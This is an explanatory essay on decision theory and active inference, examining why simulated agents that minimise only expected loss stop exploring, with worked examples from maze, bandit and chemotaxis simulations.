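# Why an agent that only minimises expected risk does not explore

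## What does it mean to minimise expected risk, and what counts as exploring?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its actions will lead to. An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The best-known rule in decision theory is to minimise expected loss, which statisticians also call risk. For each available action, the agent averages the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the lowest average. Economists describe the same rule as maximising expected utility, where utility is loss with the sign reversed.

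Expected risk does not account for what an agent learns from an action. Two actions that carry no risk can score the same even if one reveals a great deal and the other reveals nothing. Some neuroscientists have concluded that an agent that only minimises expected risk will not explore.

### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent stands in the centre of a small maze. Nothing good or bad happens in the centre. Of the left and right arms, one holds food and the other gives an electric shock, but the agent has no idea which is which. A third arm contains only a sign that points towards the food. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) simulated a rat in a maze of this kind, with a sign that was right 95% of the time. The examples below use their numbers.

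The side where the food lies is a hidden state, which is a fact that matters to the agent but that it cannot see directly. The agent sees an observation, or outcome, instead. In an example from *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), the temperature of a heat source is the hidden state, and the warmth that a sensor registers is the observation. A belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, and the term does not imply conviction or consciousness. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right.

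Bayesian updating is a way to revise beliefs after an observation. The agent multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the observation if that state were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If the sign points left, the products are 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for left and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for right. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right.

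A policy is a plan of action. In most active inference papers it is an open-loop plan, a sequence of moves such as "sign, then left" that later observations cannot change. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, a policy is usually a closed-loop plan, a rule that chooses each action based on what the agent has seen so far.

Loss is a number for how bad a result is. Goldstein, in *Statistical Decision Theory*, defines it as minus utility. In the rat's maze food has a loss of −2, a shock has a loss of 2 and everything else has a loss of 0. The expected loss of an action *a* is

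$$\rho(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s)$$

where *p(s)* is the agent's current belief in the hidden state *s* and *L(a,s)* is the loss if *s* is true. Before the rat has read the sign, the left arm comes to 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0. The right arm, the centre and the sign also come to 0, so on this measure no move beats any other. Once the belief in "left" stands at 0.95, the expected loss of the left arm falls to −1.8. The maze is the same as before and only the belief has moved.

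Any caution in an agent that minimises expected risk comes from the losses it assigns to outcomes, not from the rule for averaging them. Goldstein gives the example of an owner deciding whether to insure an item that has a 1 in 20 chance of being stolen. Without insurance, the owner's utility is 100 if there is no theft and 0 if there is. With insurance, it is 96 if there is no theft and 80 if there is. Insuring has the higher expected utility, 95.2 compared with 95. If the utility of an uninsured theft were 10 instead of 0, going without insurance would have the higher expected utility.

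### Where the rule comes from

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought loss and risk functions into statistics in 1939. According to Freeman (2008), in *Abraham Wald*, he was the first to formally treat estimation and hypothesis testing as two cases of one problem, deciding under uncertainty. One of Wald's solutions was to pick the procedure with the lowest worst-case risk, which doesn't require averaging over beliefs.

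Wald brought in beliefs through a later theorem, and *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) gives a short proof of it. One procedure dominates another if it does at least as well in every hidden state and strictly better in at least one. When there are finitely many possible states, the undominated procedures are exactly those that minimise expected loss under some belief that gives every state a positive probability. So even a statistician who wants no beliefs will, by choosing an undominated procedure, act as if they held one.

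Leonard Savage treated that belief as the agent's own in a 1954 book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already derived personal probabilities from betting behaviour, using money to measure value, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities by taking the probabilities as known. Savage's axioms yield both probabilities and utilities together (*On rereading Savage*, 2021). Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some subjective probability. The axioms don't specify what counts as an "act", which could be a single step in the maze or a complete plan for the whole visit.

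Statisticians use different names for expected loss. Rougier's "risk function" gives the expected loss of a decision rule for each value of the hidden state, and the rule's "Bayes risk" is the average of that function over the prior belief. Goldstein uses "risk" for the expected loss of a single decision under current beliefs, and "Bayes risk" for the lowest value that any decision attains. Friston and colleagues, citing James Berger's textbook on Bayesian decision theory, use "Bayesian risk" for negative expected utility under the agent's beliefs about what will follow. This is the same as Goldstein's "risk", or simply expected loss.

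Both sets of lecture notes prove that the decision rule with the lowest Bayes risk waits for the data, updates the belief and then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. This theorem is the standard justification for acting on current beliefs. But in the theorem the data arrive whatever the statistician decides, whereas in the maze the agent sees the sign only if it walks there. Goldstein treats the choice of data separately, as a decision, made before sampling, about whether to sample and how much.

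### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed in neuroscience, largely by Karl Friston's group at University College London. It represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution over outcomes, called the prior preferences. The agent has a separate distribution for the outcomes it predicts, but it also treats preferred outcomes as likely, which Da Costa and colleagues call an optimism bias. The loss of an outcome *o* is then its negative log probability under the prior preferences, −ln *P(o)*, which information theorists call surprise or surprisal.

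The rat's losses of −2, 0 and 2 are negative log probabilities minus a constant, which is why one of them is below zero even though a negative log probability cannot be. If food, nothing and shock are the only outcomes, the matching preferences are probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the negative logs of these are 0.14, 2.14 and 4.14. Each is 2.14 higher than the loss in the simulation. Adding the same constant to every loss does not change which action has the lowest average loss.

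Preferences here are measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A gap of 3 nats corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, as Friston and colleagues note, and the 4 nats between food and shock to about 55 to 1. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, gave a simulated mouse much stronger preferences, 6 for finding the cheese and −6 for choosing the wrong arm, which makes the odds about 163,000 to 1. The scale doesn't affect the choices of an agent that considers only expected loss, because multiplying every loss by ten leaves the best action unchanged. It can affect them once another quantity in nats is added to the expected loss.

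### Bandits and regret

An agent exploits when it acts on its current beliefs to get the best immediate result, and explores when it acts to improve those beliefs. It must choose between them when no single action does both. The simplest setting for this choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm pays out randomly around an average that the player doesn't know, and the player learns about an arm only by pulling it.

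William Thompson raised the problem in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described it using two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose, on average, up to 50 cents a toss compared with someone who knows the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails reduces the worst-case average loss to 17.2 cents a toss over a long run. Robbins then described a rule whose average loss per toss approaches zero as the tosses continue, whatever the coins' biases. The player tosses the coin with the better average so far, except on certain tosses chosen in advance, when the rule specifies which coin to use regardless of the results. These exceptions make up a vanishing share of all tosses.

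Robbins called the shortfall a loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". The modern word is regret. In the notation of *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), the regret after *n* plays is

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_i \mu_i\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]$$

where *μ\** is the average payoff of the best arm, *μᵢ* that of arm *i*, and *Tᵢ(n)* the number of times the player has pulled arm *i*. With coins that land heads 60% and 50% of the time, a player who gives the worse coin 30 tosses out of 100 has a regret of three heads. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that even the best strategies have regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. That is slow: between a thousand plays and a million, the logarithm only doubles. A player who has settled for good on the worse coin sees regret grow a thousandfold over the same stretch.

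An agent calculates expected loss by averaging over its beliefs, which may be mistaken. Regret depends on the true payoffs, which the agent never sees. A player who chooses the coin with the lowest expected loss at every toss can still accumulate regret without limit.

Friston and colleagues describe their maze as a bandit "with a twist". Each toss in Robbins's game gives the player both a payoff and information. The sign in the maze gives no payoff and is useful only for guiding what the agent does afterwards.

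### Two ways to explore and two things to find out

The crudest way to explore is at random. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents this as the simplest remedy for the failure of the purely greedy strategy in bandits. Directed exploration instead favours the actions the agent knows least about. The algorithm UCB1 adds a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*) to each arm's average payoff, where *n* is the total number of plays and *nᵢ* is the number of times that arm has been pulled. After 100 plays, an arm with an average of 0.6 and 90 pulls scores 0.92, while an arm with an average of 0.4 and 10 pulls scores 1.36, so UCB1 selects the second arm next. UCB1's regret grows only logarithmically, which matches the growth rate in Lai and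 Robbins's limit.

In the maze, an ε-greedy agent occasionally reaches the sign by chance, while a directed explorer goes there on purpose. Both end up with the same belief. The dispute over risk-only agents is about directed exploration, since any agent may learn something by accident.

An agent can also be uncertain about the present state, such as where the food is today, or about how the world works, such as how often a corner gives a shock or how reliable a sign is. The second kind is uncertainty about the parameters of the agent's model. Friston and colleagues call information about states salience and information about parameters novelty. Uncertainty about the food's location can return each morning because the food may move between visits, whereas the agent has less to learn from each further visit to a corner with a fixed shock rate.

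Entropy is the usual measure of how uncertain a belief is:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s)$$

The entropy of a belief is zero when the belief is certain and ln 2 = 0.69 nats when food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The information gain of an observation is the average amount by which it lowers this entropy. A perfect sign shows which side the food is on, so its information gain is the full 0.69 nats. A sign that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.20 nats of entropy, so its information gain is about 0.49 nats. Information gain does not measure usefulness. If the food were equally likely to be red or green, a sign that revealed its colour would also have an information gain of 0.69 nats, but it would not help a rat find the food.

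An active inference agent minimises expected free energy, which in its common form is the expected loss of an action minus the action's information gain.

### The claim

Friston and colleagues report that exploration disappears when they replace expected free energy with Bayesian risk. In a maze with shocks in unknown places, their rat makes one move, then "returns to its original location and just sits there". Sajid and colleagues conclude more broadly from their own maze that agents which maximise expected utility do worse because they don't seek out informative cues.

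The claim is that an agent which minimises expected loss under its current beliefs, with no separate term for information, will settle in a place it has found safe and learn nothing more about other places. This does not specify how many moves ahead the agent looks, or whether its plans account for what it may learn before it chooses again.

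## What do risk-only agents do in simulations?

The evidence that risk-only agents stop exploring comes from very small simulated worlds: a grid of squares, several versions of the three-armed maze and a chemical gradient. In each, the researchers compared an agent that values information with one that doesn't. The rat on the grid is the clearest example of an agent that stops exploring permanently.

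### Sixty-four moves on a grid

Friston and colleagues use an 8 by 8 grid. On each turn, the rat moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. It then receives either a safe outcome, with a loss of −1, or a mild shock, with a loss of 1. The rat always knows which square it is on, but not which squares give shocks. It has no preference among equally safe squares.

For each square, the rat keeps one tally of safe outcomes and another of shocks, and it estimates the chance of a shock by dividing the shock tally by the total of both. To simulate a rat that had never been in the maze, Friston and colleagues started each tally at 1/64, a small fraction of a single observation. The rat therefore believes an unvisited square has a 50% chance of a shock, and one safe visit cuts this to about 1.5% for that square. The rat makes 64 moves and updates its tallies after each.

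When the rat minimises expected free energy, it gains from visiting squares it knows little about. A square no longer offers this gain once the rat has been there, so the rat keeps moving to new ones and reaches nearly every square within the 64 moves. The rat that minimises only expected loss returns to its starting square after one step and never visits more than two squares.

Under this rule, the rat stays where it is because a square it has found safe has a lower expected loss than one it has never entered. The single step at the beginning is harder to explain, but it may result from a tie, since every square has the same expected loss until the rat has learned something.

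Staying on a safe square is the best the rat can do by its own standard, because −1 is the lowest loss any square can give and a safe square gives it on every move. The exploring rat learns the layout of the maze, but it gets shocked while doing so and has no later use for what it has learned. So the simulation shows that exploration stops, but not that stopping makes the rat worse off.

Not knowing the maze would matter if the rat preferred a particular location. Friston and colleagues ran a version in which it prefers to be near the centre and visits the maze five times, making eight moves each time. A rat that minimised expected free energy and planned four moves ahead needed four visits to learn enough to take the shortest safe path. They report no results for a risk-only rat in this version, where sitting still would have kept it away from its preferred location. They also don't state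 how many moves ahead the rat that sat still was planning, so we can't tell from that result whether planning further ahead would have made it move.

### A rat that is stuck for another reason

In a further simulation on the same grid, a rat that minimises expected loss can get stuck even though it knows from the start which squares give shocks and has nothing to learn. It prefers squares closer to the centre. Friston and colleagues varied only how far ahead it planned. When it plans one or three moves ahead, the rat walks to the square nearest the centre on its own side of a barrier of shocks and stays there. To get any closer, it would first have to move away, and it doesn't plan far enough ahead to see the benefit of the detour. When it plans four moves ahead, it goes round the barrier and reaches the centre by the shortest path, in eight moves.

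Both cases end with a rat that won't leave its square, so an observer who saw only the movements could easily confuse them. But the rat at the barrier already knows the whole maze. No square offers any information gain, so adding an information term to its calculation wouldn't change its choices, and it needs a longer plan instead. The barrier simulation is therefore evidence about planning depth and shouldn't count towards the claim that risk-only agents fail to explore.

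### Indifference in the three-armed maze

Friston and colleagues gave each simulated rat 32 trials of two moves in the maze with the sign, starting from the centre every time. After the first couple of trials, the food was always on the left. Each rat carried over what it had learned about the food's location from one trial to the next, so the sign was useful early on but redundant later. Friston and colleagues looked at when each rat stopped consulting the sign and went straight to the left arm.

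The simulations compared three rats. The first minimised expected free energy and planned both moves, working out what it would believe after each possible observation. It visited the sign first and then collected the food until trial 16, when it began going straight to the left arm.

Another rat also minimised expected free energy but looked only one move ahead. It too started with the sign, though with less confidence, and it still had a sizeable probability of staying in the centre. It switched at trial 10, earlier than the rat that planned further ahead. Friston and colleagues attribute this to the shorter horizon, which makes the rat undervalue the sign and so lose interest in it sooner. Losing interest sooner helps in a maze where the food has stopped moving.

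The last rat looked one move ahead and minimised only expected loss. It was equally likely to choose the centre or the sign. On trials when it happened to visit the sign, it knew where to go next and went there. On other trials it stayed in the centre and learned nothing about the food. After enough trials it began to go straight to the left arm, with fairly low confidence. Friston and colleagues do not say on which trial this began.

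This failure is milder than the one on the grid. The risk-only rat doesn't avoid the sign, and it uses the sign's information properly whenever it gets it by chance. It even ends up with the right habit. But it has no reason to prefer the sign to the centre, and a small difference can break that tie. When Friston and colleagues attached a small penalty to the sign, even the information-seeking rat with a one-move horizon stayed in the centre.

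Friston and colleagues removed the information term only from the rat that looked one move ahead. They did not run a risk-only rat that planned both moves and accounted for what it would learn from the sign, so their result can't separate the effect of having no information term from the effect of a short horizon.

Sajid and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated mouse over 50 trials. They prevented the mouse from learning between trials, so it began each one believing that the cheese was equally likely to be on either side. The cheese was on the same side in every trial except 10 to 12 and 30, when it was on the other. The sign was fully reliable. The arms delivered the expected result 98% of the time, and a mouse that entered one could not leave it.

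The mouse chose among ten policies, each a fixed pair of moves. In four, it stayed in the centre for its first move, then stayed again, went left, went right or went to the sign. In another four, it went to the sign first, then stayed there, returned to the centre, went left or went right. In the remaining two, it went directly into one of the arms and had to stay there.

Sajid and colleagues gave this choice to three agents. The one that minimised expected free energy went to the sign and then to the cheese on every trial. The one that maximised information gain also went to the sign, but then it had nothing left to learn, so it stayed there or wandered back to the centre and rarely got any cheese.

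The agent that maximised expected utility split its first moves evenly between the centre and the sign. If it went to the sign, it then went to the arm that the sign indicated. If it stayed in the centre, it learned nothing about where the cheese was, and its second move could take it left, right or down to the sign. If it went to the sign then, the trial ended before it could use the information. On the first trial, it waited in the centre and then entered the arm without the cheese.

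The mouse shows the same indifference as the rat, and does so on every trial because it forgets everything between trials. This also means it can't get locked into a belief, so the experiment can't show an early mistake perpetuating itself. The mouse's poor results come from choosing at random on each of the 50 trials.

### An unexplained preference for the centre

Both sets of results are odd given the stated losses, under which a blind visit to an arm ties with the centre and the sign at an expected loss of zero. A rat that cares only about expected loss should therefore begin about half of its early trials by walking blindly into an arm. Friston and colleagues state in their introduction that every move in this game has the same Bayesian risk, yet the risk-only rat in their simulation starts out undecided between only the centre and the sign.

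The mouse presents the same difficulty. Its utilities of 6 and −6 also cancel out, but none of the three agents ever started a trial by entering an arm. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to the mouse's uncertainty about where the cheese is. That can't be the whole explanation for the agent that maximises expected utility, because it is just as uncertain after spending its first move in the centre, and it does enter the arms then.

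One possible explanation is that the penalty for a shock was larger in the simulation than the published figures suggest. Some support comes from pymdp's *Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task*, a tutorial that rebuilds the rat's maze to test the open-source Python library's planning code. The tutorial sets the reward at 2, as in the original, but the punishment at −6. With those values, a blind visit to an arm has an expected loss of 2 and is clearly worse than staying in the centre.

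The tutorial has no risk-only agent, but its information-seeking agents avoid the arms as Friston and colleagues describe. On its first move, the agent that uses the library's standard planner chooses the sign with probability 81%, the centre with 18% and each arm with 0.4%. An agent that also works out how its beliefs would change chooses the sign with probability 98%.

The standard planner's figures are easy to reproduce by hand. Each place gets a score, which is its information gain minus its expected loss. The centre scores 0 and the sign 0.49. An arm scores 0.69 − 2 = −1.31, because a visit reveals for certain where the food is but has an expected loss of 2. The planner multiplies each score by three, takes the exponential and rescales the results so they add up to one:

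$$p(a) \propto e^{3\,\times\,\text{score}(a)}$$

This gives 81%, 18% and 0.4%, as in the tutorial. If the punishment were −2 instead of −6, an arm would score 0.69, and the probabilities would be 37% for each arm, 21% for the sign and 5% for the centre. An information-seeking rat would then usually skip the sign and try an arm to find out where the food was.

The published costs are therefore also hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the information-seeking rat. In the original simulation, the rat that looked one move ahead ranked the sign first and the centre second. With costs of −2 and 2, it should have ranked an arm above the centre, because an arm has the same expected loss and gives at least some information, even if its payoff is not fully reliable. Friston and colleagues remark that staying in the centre protects this rat from bad outcomes, which would make sense if shocks weighed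 more heavily than food. But the costs they report are equal in size, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

How much we can conclude from the maze results depends partly on whether the simulated rat hesitates between two places or among four. The difference is considerable because entering an arm is a way to find out where the food is, so a rat with a four-way tie learns by accident more often than one with a two-way tie.

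### When all four moves tie

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which the tie does include the arms. A player starts in the centre of the maze and makes two moves. Each turn spent in one arm pays $1,000, and each turn in the other loses $1,000. The sign is always right. A player who enters the losing arm on the first move can leave it on the second.

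For a player who maximises expected reward and considers the first move by itself, all four places are worth $0. Da Costa and colleagues assume that the player then picks one at random. Three times out of four, the player leaves the centre, learns where the money is and collects it on the second move. Otherwise, the player stays in the centre, learns nothing and has to guess again.

Da Costa and colleagues compare this player with one who maximises expected reward plus information gain, and with one who minimises expected free energy. In this example, minimising expected free energy also makes the player avoid gambles that could bring a large loss. The averages in the table follow from the payoffs they list.

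| The player goes by | First move | Winnings after two moves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Any of the four places | $2,000 (25%), $1,000 (31%), $0 (38%) or −$1,000 (6%) | $750 |
| Expected reward plus information gain | The sign or either arm | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, equally likely | $1,000 |
| Expected free energy | The sign | Always $1,000 | $1,000 |

The player who goes by reward alone earns $250 less on average, entirely because the player sometimes stays put. This is a real loss, but the player still behaves very differently from an agent that finds a safe place and never leaves. The result also depends heavily on how the player breaks ties, which expected reward does not determine. A player who always stayed put when tied would never leave the centre and would win nothing, while one who always broke ties in favour of the sign would win $1,000 every time.

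Very small changes to the payoffs have the same effect. Da Costa and colleagues point out that a $1 penalty for being in the centre makes the reward-maximising player leave it every time. If the loss in the bad arm is also $1,001 instead of $1,000, going to the sign becomes the best first move, and the player behaves like the one who minimises expected free energy.

They don't recommend this as a solution. The designer has no principled way to decide whether the bad arm should cost $1,001 or $1,005, and in a more complicated environment that difference could change the agent's behaviour in unintended ways. They advise leaving the true payoffs alone and putting the value of information in the objective. For the claim about risk-only agents, though, the example is a reason not to read too much into a tie. If a dollar more or less decides whether the agent explores a maze, the result depends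 as much on the choice of payoffs as on the rule.

### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Besides failing to find something out, as in the mazes, a risk-only agent can hold a false belief and act in a way that keeps it from ever discovering the mistake. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, found this in simulated agents based loosely on the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. They chose this behaviour because it is simple to analyse, and they do not present their agents as a realistic account of bacteria.

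At each step the agent senses only whether it is facing towards the source of the chemical or away from it. It can then run, which moves it one unit forward, or tumble, which turns it to face a random direction. A good strategy is to run when facing the source and tumble when facing away. But the agent starts with a randomly generated model of what running and tumbling do, and it has to correct this model from experience.

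Tschantz and colleagues trained agents with four strategies for choosing actions. The first group took whichever action seemed more likely to leave them facing the source, which amounts to minimising expected loss. The second took the action they expected to give the most information about how the world works. The third combined both aims by minimising expected free energy, and the fourth acted at random. The researchers trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and training length.

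The models were then tested by placing each agent 400 units from the source and letting it move for 1,000 steps without further learning. All agents now chose actions by minimising expected free energy, so any differences had to come from what they had learned. More training brought agents closer to the source under three of the strategies, but agents that had pursued only the goal barely improved however long they trained.

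To test whether these agents needed more time, Tschantz and colleagues extended the training to 4,000 steps and counted how many agents failed to get even 50 units closer to the source. Of the agents trained on the goal alone, 36% failed. None of the others failed, including those trained on random actions. Training for 10,000 steps made no difference.

The researchers examined one of the failed models, chosen at random. Its agent tumbled all the time, even when it was already facing the source, because the model wrongly predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing the right way. The agent could have discovered this error only by running, which it never did. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap", in which a poor early model leads to poor choices, and those choices produce only data that don't correct the model.

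The tumbling agent is stronger evidence of harm than the rat on the grid. The rat had found a place where it could not do better, whereas the tumbling agent was doing badly by its own preferences and had a better action available at every step. Its lock-in also didn't depend on a tie, because it preferred tumbling outright.

Even so, lock-in was not inevitable. Nearly two-thirds of the goal-driven agents made at least some progress towards the source, and whether an agent did so depended partly on its random starting model. But the threshold for progress was only 50 units out of 400, and the group's average result hardly improved with training, so many of the agents that reached the threshold had probably still learned little.

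The random agents had no information term, yet none of them got stuck, because they tried running and tumbling in every situation often enough to learn what each action did. In this experiment, then, any source of variety was enough to prevent a bad bootstrap, and the agents didn't have to value information as such. That is partly because the world was so small. With two actions and two things to sense, random choices soon cover every combination, and the random agents' models were as accurate as those of the information-seeking agents. When Tschantz and colleagues repeated the comparison in a world with many more states, the information-seeking agents learned considerably more accurate models than the random ones.

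A more accurate model did not always make an agent more successful. The agents that minimised expected free energy had less accurate models overall than the random agents, but they needed fewer training steps to learn to reach the source. They spent much of their time running towards it, so they learned more about that situation, which mattered most for the task, than about others. The goal-driven agents had the least accurate models.

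Tschantz and colleagues also gave a faulty model to an agent that minimised expected free energy, to see how it would recover. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps because the model favoured tumbling. With each tumble it had less left to learn about tumbling, while running stayed as unfamiliar as before. Eventually the information it could gain from running outweighed running's apparent disadvantage. The agent ran, found that it was still facing the source, and kept running.

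## Why does information carry no weight in the calculation?

The rats and mice in these simulations learn correctly from whatever they observe. A rat that happens to read the sign then goes to the arm it points to. But the prospect of learning has no effect on the rat's earlier decision whether to read the sign. This follows from the arithmetic of averages and holds for any losses and any sign, as long as the agent treats its later moves as fixed.

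### Why the good and bad news cancel

Expected loss is linear in the agent's belief, which means that equal changes in belief produce equal changes in expected loss. In the rat's maze, where food has a loss of −2 and a shock a loss of 2, the expected loss of the left arm is

$$-2p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 4p$$

where *p* is the rat's belief that the food is on the left. Each extra 0.1 of belief lowers the expected loss by 0.4, whatever the rat believed to begin with. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses the same rule for problems with many moves: the expected reward of each move is the sum of the possible rewards, weighted by the agent's belief at that point.

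An agent's current belief also equals the average of the beliefs it might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the rat believes with probability 0.8 that the food is on the left, and the sign is right 95% of the time. The rat can work out in advance that the sign will point left with probability 0.77, which would raise its belief to 0.987, and right with probability 0.23, which would lower its belief to 0.174. The weighted average of these two possible beliefs is 0.8, the same as the rat's current belief.

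This is true of any observation, because

$$\sum_o p(o)\,p(s\mid o) = \sum_o p(s,o) = p(s)$$

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes beliefs as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. An agent that expected its belief to rise would have good reason to raise it now. According to *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), it follows that if just thinking about what it will probably observe gives an agent reason to change its belief, its original model was faulty or incomplete.

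Together, the two properties remove information from the calculation. Take an action *a* that the agent will carry out whatever it observes. Its expected loss, averaged over the possible observations, is

$$\sum_o p(o)\sum_s p(s\mid o)\,L(a,s) = \sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s) = \rho(a)$$

which is its expected loss without any observation. For the rat with a belief of 0.8, the left arm has an expected loss of −1.2. If the sign points left, this improves to −1.95, and if it points right, it worsens to 1.30. Weighted by 0.77 and 0.23, these average −1.2 again. They would not cancel if the rat could plan to switch arms whenever the sign pointed right.

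Entropy behaves differently because it is not linear in the belief. A perfect sign reduces it from 0.69 nats to zero whichever way it points, so the average afterwards is also zero. An information term can therefore favour the sign when expected loss can't. *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) also distinguishes ordinary rewards, whose expected value is linear in the belief, from measures of information, which are not linear.

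### Planning further ahead with fixed moves

A longer plan doesn't help if its moves are fixed. Wei writes the belief that such a planner assigns to its future self as

$$b'(s') = \sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

where *b* is the present belief and *P(s′|s,a)* is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. This formula allows for changes in the world, but it contains no observation. Since the food doesn't move during a trial, a rat that plans to visit the sign still assigns a probability of 0.5 to each side for the time after the visit.

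Wei calls this planner "naive" because it plans as if it could never update its beliefs. It does update them when an observation arrives, but then makes its next plan on the same assumption. According to Wei, the usual form of expected free energy relies on the same open-loop beliefs and adds information gain to the reward for each step. Without the information gain, nothing in the calculation depends on what the agent could learn.

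Sajid and colleagues' mouse, which has ten policies, each a fixed pair of moves, is an example. The utilities are 6 and −6 and the arms are 98% reliable, so entering the arm with the cheese has an expected utility of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76, and entering the other arm has an expected utility of −5.76. The table shows four of the policies, assuming the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm.

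| Policy | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, then stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, then left | 5.76 | −5.76 | 0 |
| Sign, then left | 5.76 | −5.76 | 0 |
| Sign, then right | −5.76 | 5.76 | 0 |

"Stay, then left" and "sign, then left" have identical rows. After visiting the sign, the mouse would know where the cheese was, but a fixed policy sends it left regardless. A policy of going wherever the sign pointed would be worth 5.76, but it isn't one of the ten.

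All these policies are worth zero because the odds are even, but the sign would add nothing even if the odds were uneven. If the mouse believed with probability 0.6 that the cheese was on the left, "stay, then left" and "sign, then left" would both be worth 1.15.

### A safe square on the grid

On Friston and colleagues' grid, the rat starts with tallies of 1/64 for safe outcomes and 1/64 for shocks on every square. One safe visit raises the safe tally to 65/64, so the rat estimates the chance of another safe outcome at 65/66. With losses of −1 and 1, the expected loss of staying is

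$$-\frac{65}{66} + \frac{1}{66} = -0.97$$

An unvisited square has equal tallies and an expected loss of 0, so staying is better by 0.97. After ten safe visits, staying has an expected loss of −0.997, while an unvisited square still has an expected loss of 0. The rat's preference for staying grows slightly with every move.

The agent would make the same choice with any equal starting tallies, so their unusually small size doesn't cause this. For example, if they were 1 instead of 1/64, one safe visit would give an expected loss of −0.33, which is still below 0.

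The calculation also treats ignorance the same as a well-established 50% risk. A square with tallies of 1/64 and 1/64 has an expected loss of 0, and so does one where the rat has counted 100 safe outcomes and 100 shocks. A single visit to the unknown square would move its estimated chance of safety from one half to either 65/66 or 1/66, whereas another visit to the well-known square would barely change its estimate. But the possible estimates for the unknown square average one half, so the two squares score the same.

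Looking further ahead with fixed moves makes no difference either. Staying on the safe square for ten moves has an expected loss of −9.7, ten times that of a single move, while stepping onto an unvisited square and staying there for ten moves has an expected loss of 0.

Under this rule, the rat would still have moved if its first square had given a shock. The expected loss of staying would then have been 0.97, so any unvisited neighbour would have looked better, and the rat would have kept trying new squares until it found a safe one. A risk-only agent searches until it finds an option with a lower expected loss than it estimates for the untried ones.

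### An unlucky first pull

On the grid, stopping cost the rat nothing. A bandit with two arms shows how the same arithmetic can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent knows that one arm pays out 45% of the time. It knows nothing about the other, so it considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The unknown arm in fact pays out 80% of the time. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the agent's estimate for that arm is

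$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The estimate starts at 0.5, so the agent tries the unknown arm first. It goes back to the safe arm as soon as the estimate falls below 0.45.

| Results from the unknown arm | Estimate | Next choice | Probability of these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | Unknown arm | 1 |
| Failure | 0.33 | Safe arm, for ever | 0.2 |
| Success | 0.67 | Unknown arm | 0.8 |
| Success, failure | 0.50 | Unknown arm | 0.16 |
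| Success, failure, failure | 0.40 | Safe arm, for ever | 0.032 |

The agent therefore abandons the better arm within three pulls with probability 0.2 + 0.032 = 0.232. Including longer sequences raises the total to just under 25%. Most of this probability comes from the very beginning, when a single result can change the estimate a lot.

An agent that gives up on the unknown arm after one failure still believes there is a 30% chance that the arm is better, meaning that it pays out more than 45% of the time. But only the arm's average payout rate under the agent's belief, which is one third, enters the expected loss, so the agent never tries the arm again to find out.

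If the safe arm paid out 55% of the time, the agent would never try the unknown arm, because it initially estimates that arm's payout rate at only 50%.

### What keeps the agent locked in

The agent doesn't pull the unknown arm, so it gets no data about it. Its estimate for that arm stays at one third, and the safe arm looks better again on the next turn. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible outcomes over an unlimited number of turns. Either agents keep choosing an arm and their estimate converges on its true average, or they eventually stop choosing it and get no new information about it.

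Lock-in requires that the agent gets feedback only from the option it chooses. An investor who doesn't buy a share can still follow its price, and an agent that could see what the unknown arm would have paid would soon discover its mistake. The options must also be unrelated, so that the agent can't learn about one from another. Banihashem and colleagues assume this in their basic model, and the rat on the grid keeps a separate tally for each square. In the three-armed maze, by contrast, finding a shock on the left reveals that the food is on the right.

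The agent must also learn nothing from the safe option that could change the ranking. Suppose the agent estimated that the safe arm paid out 45% of the time, but the true rate was 30%. As it kept pulling that arm, its estimate would fall below one third, and it would return to the unknown arm.

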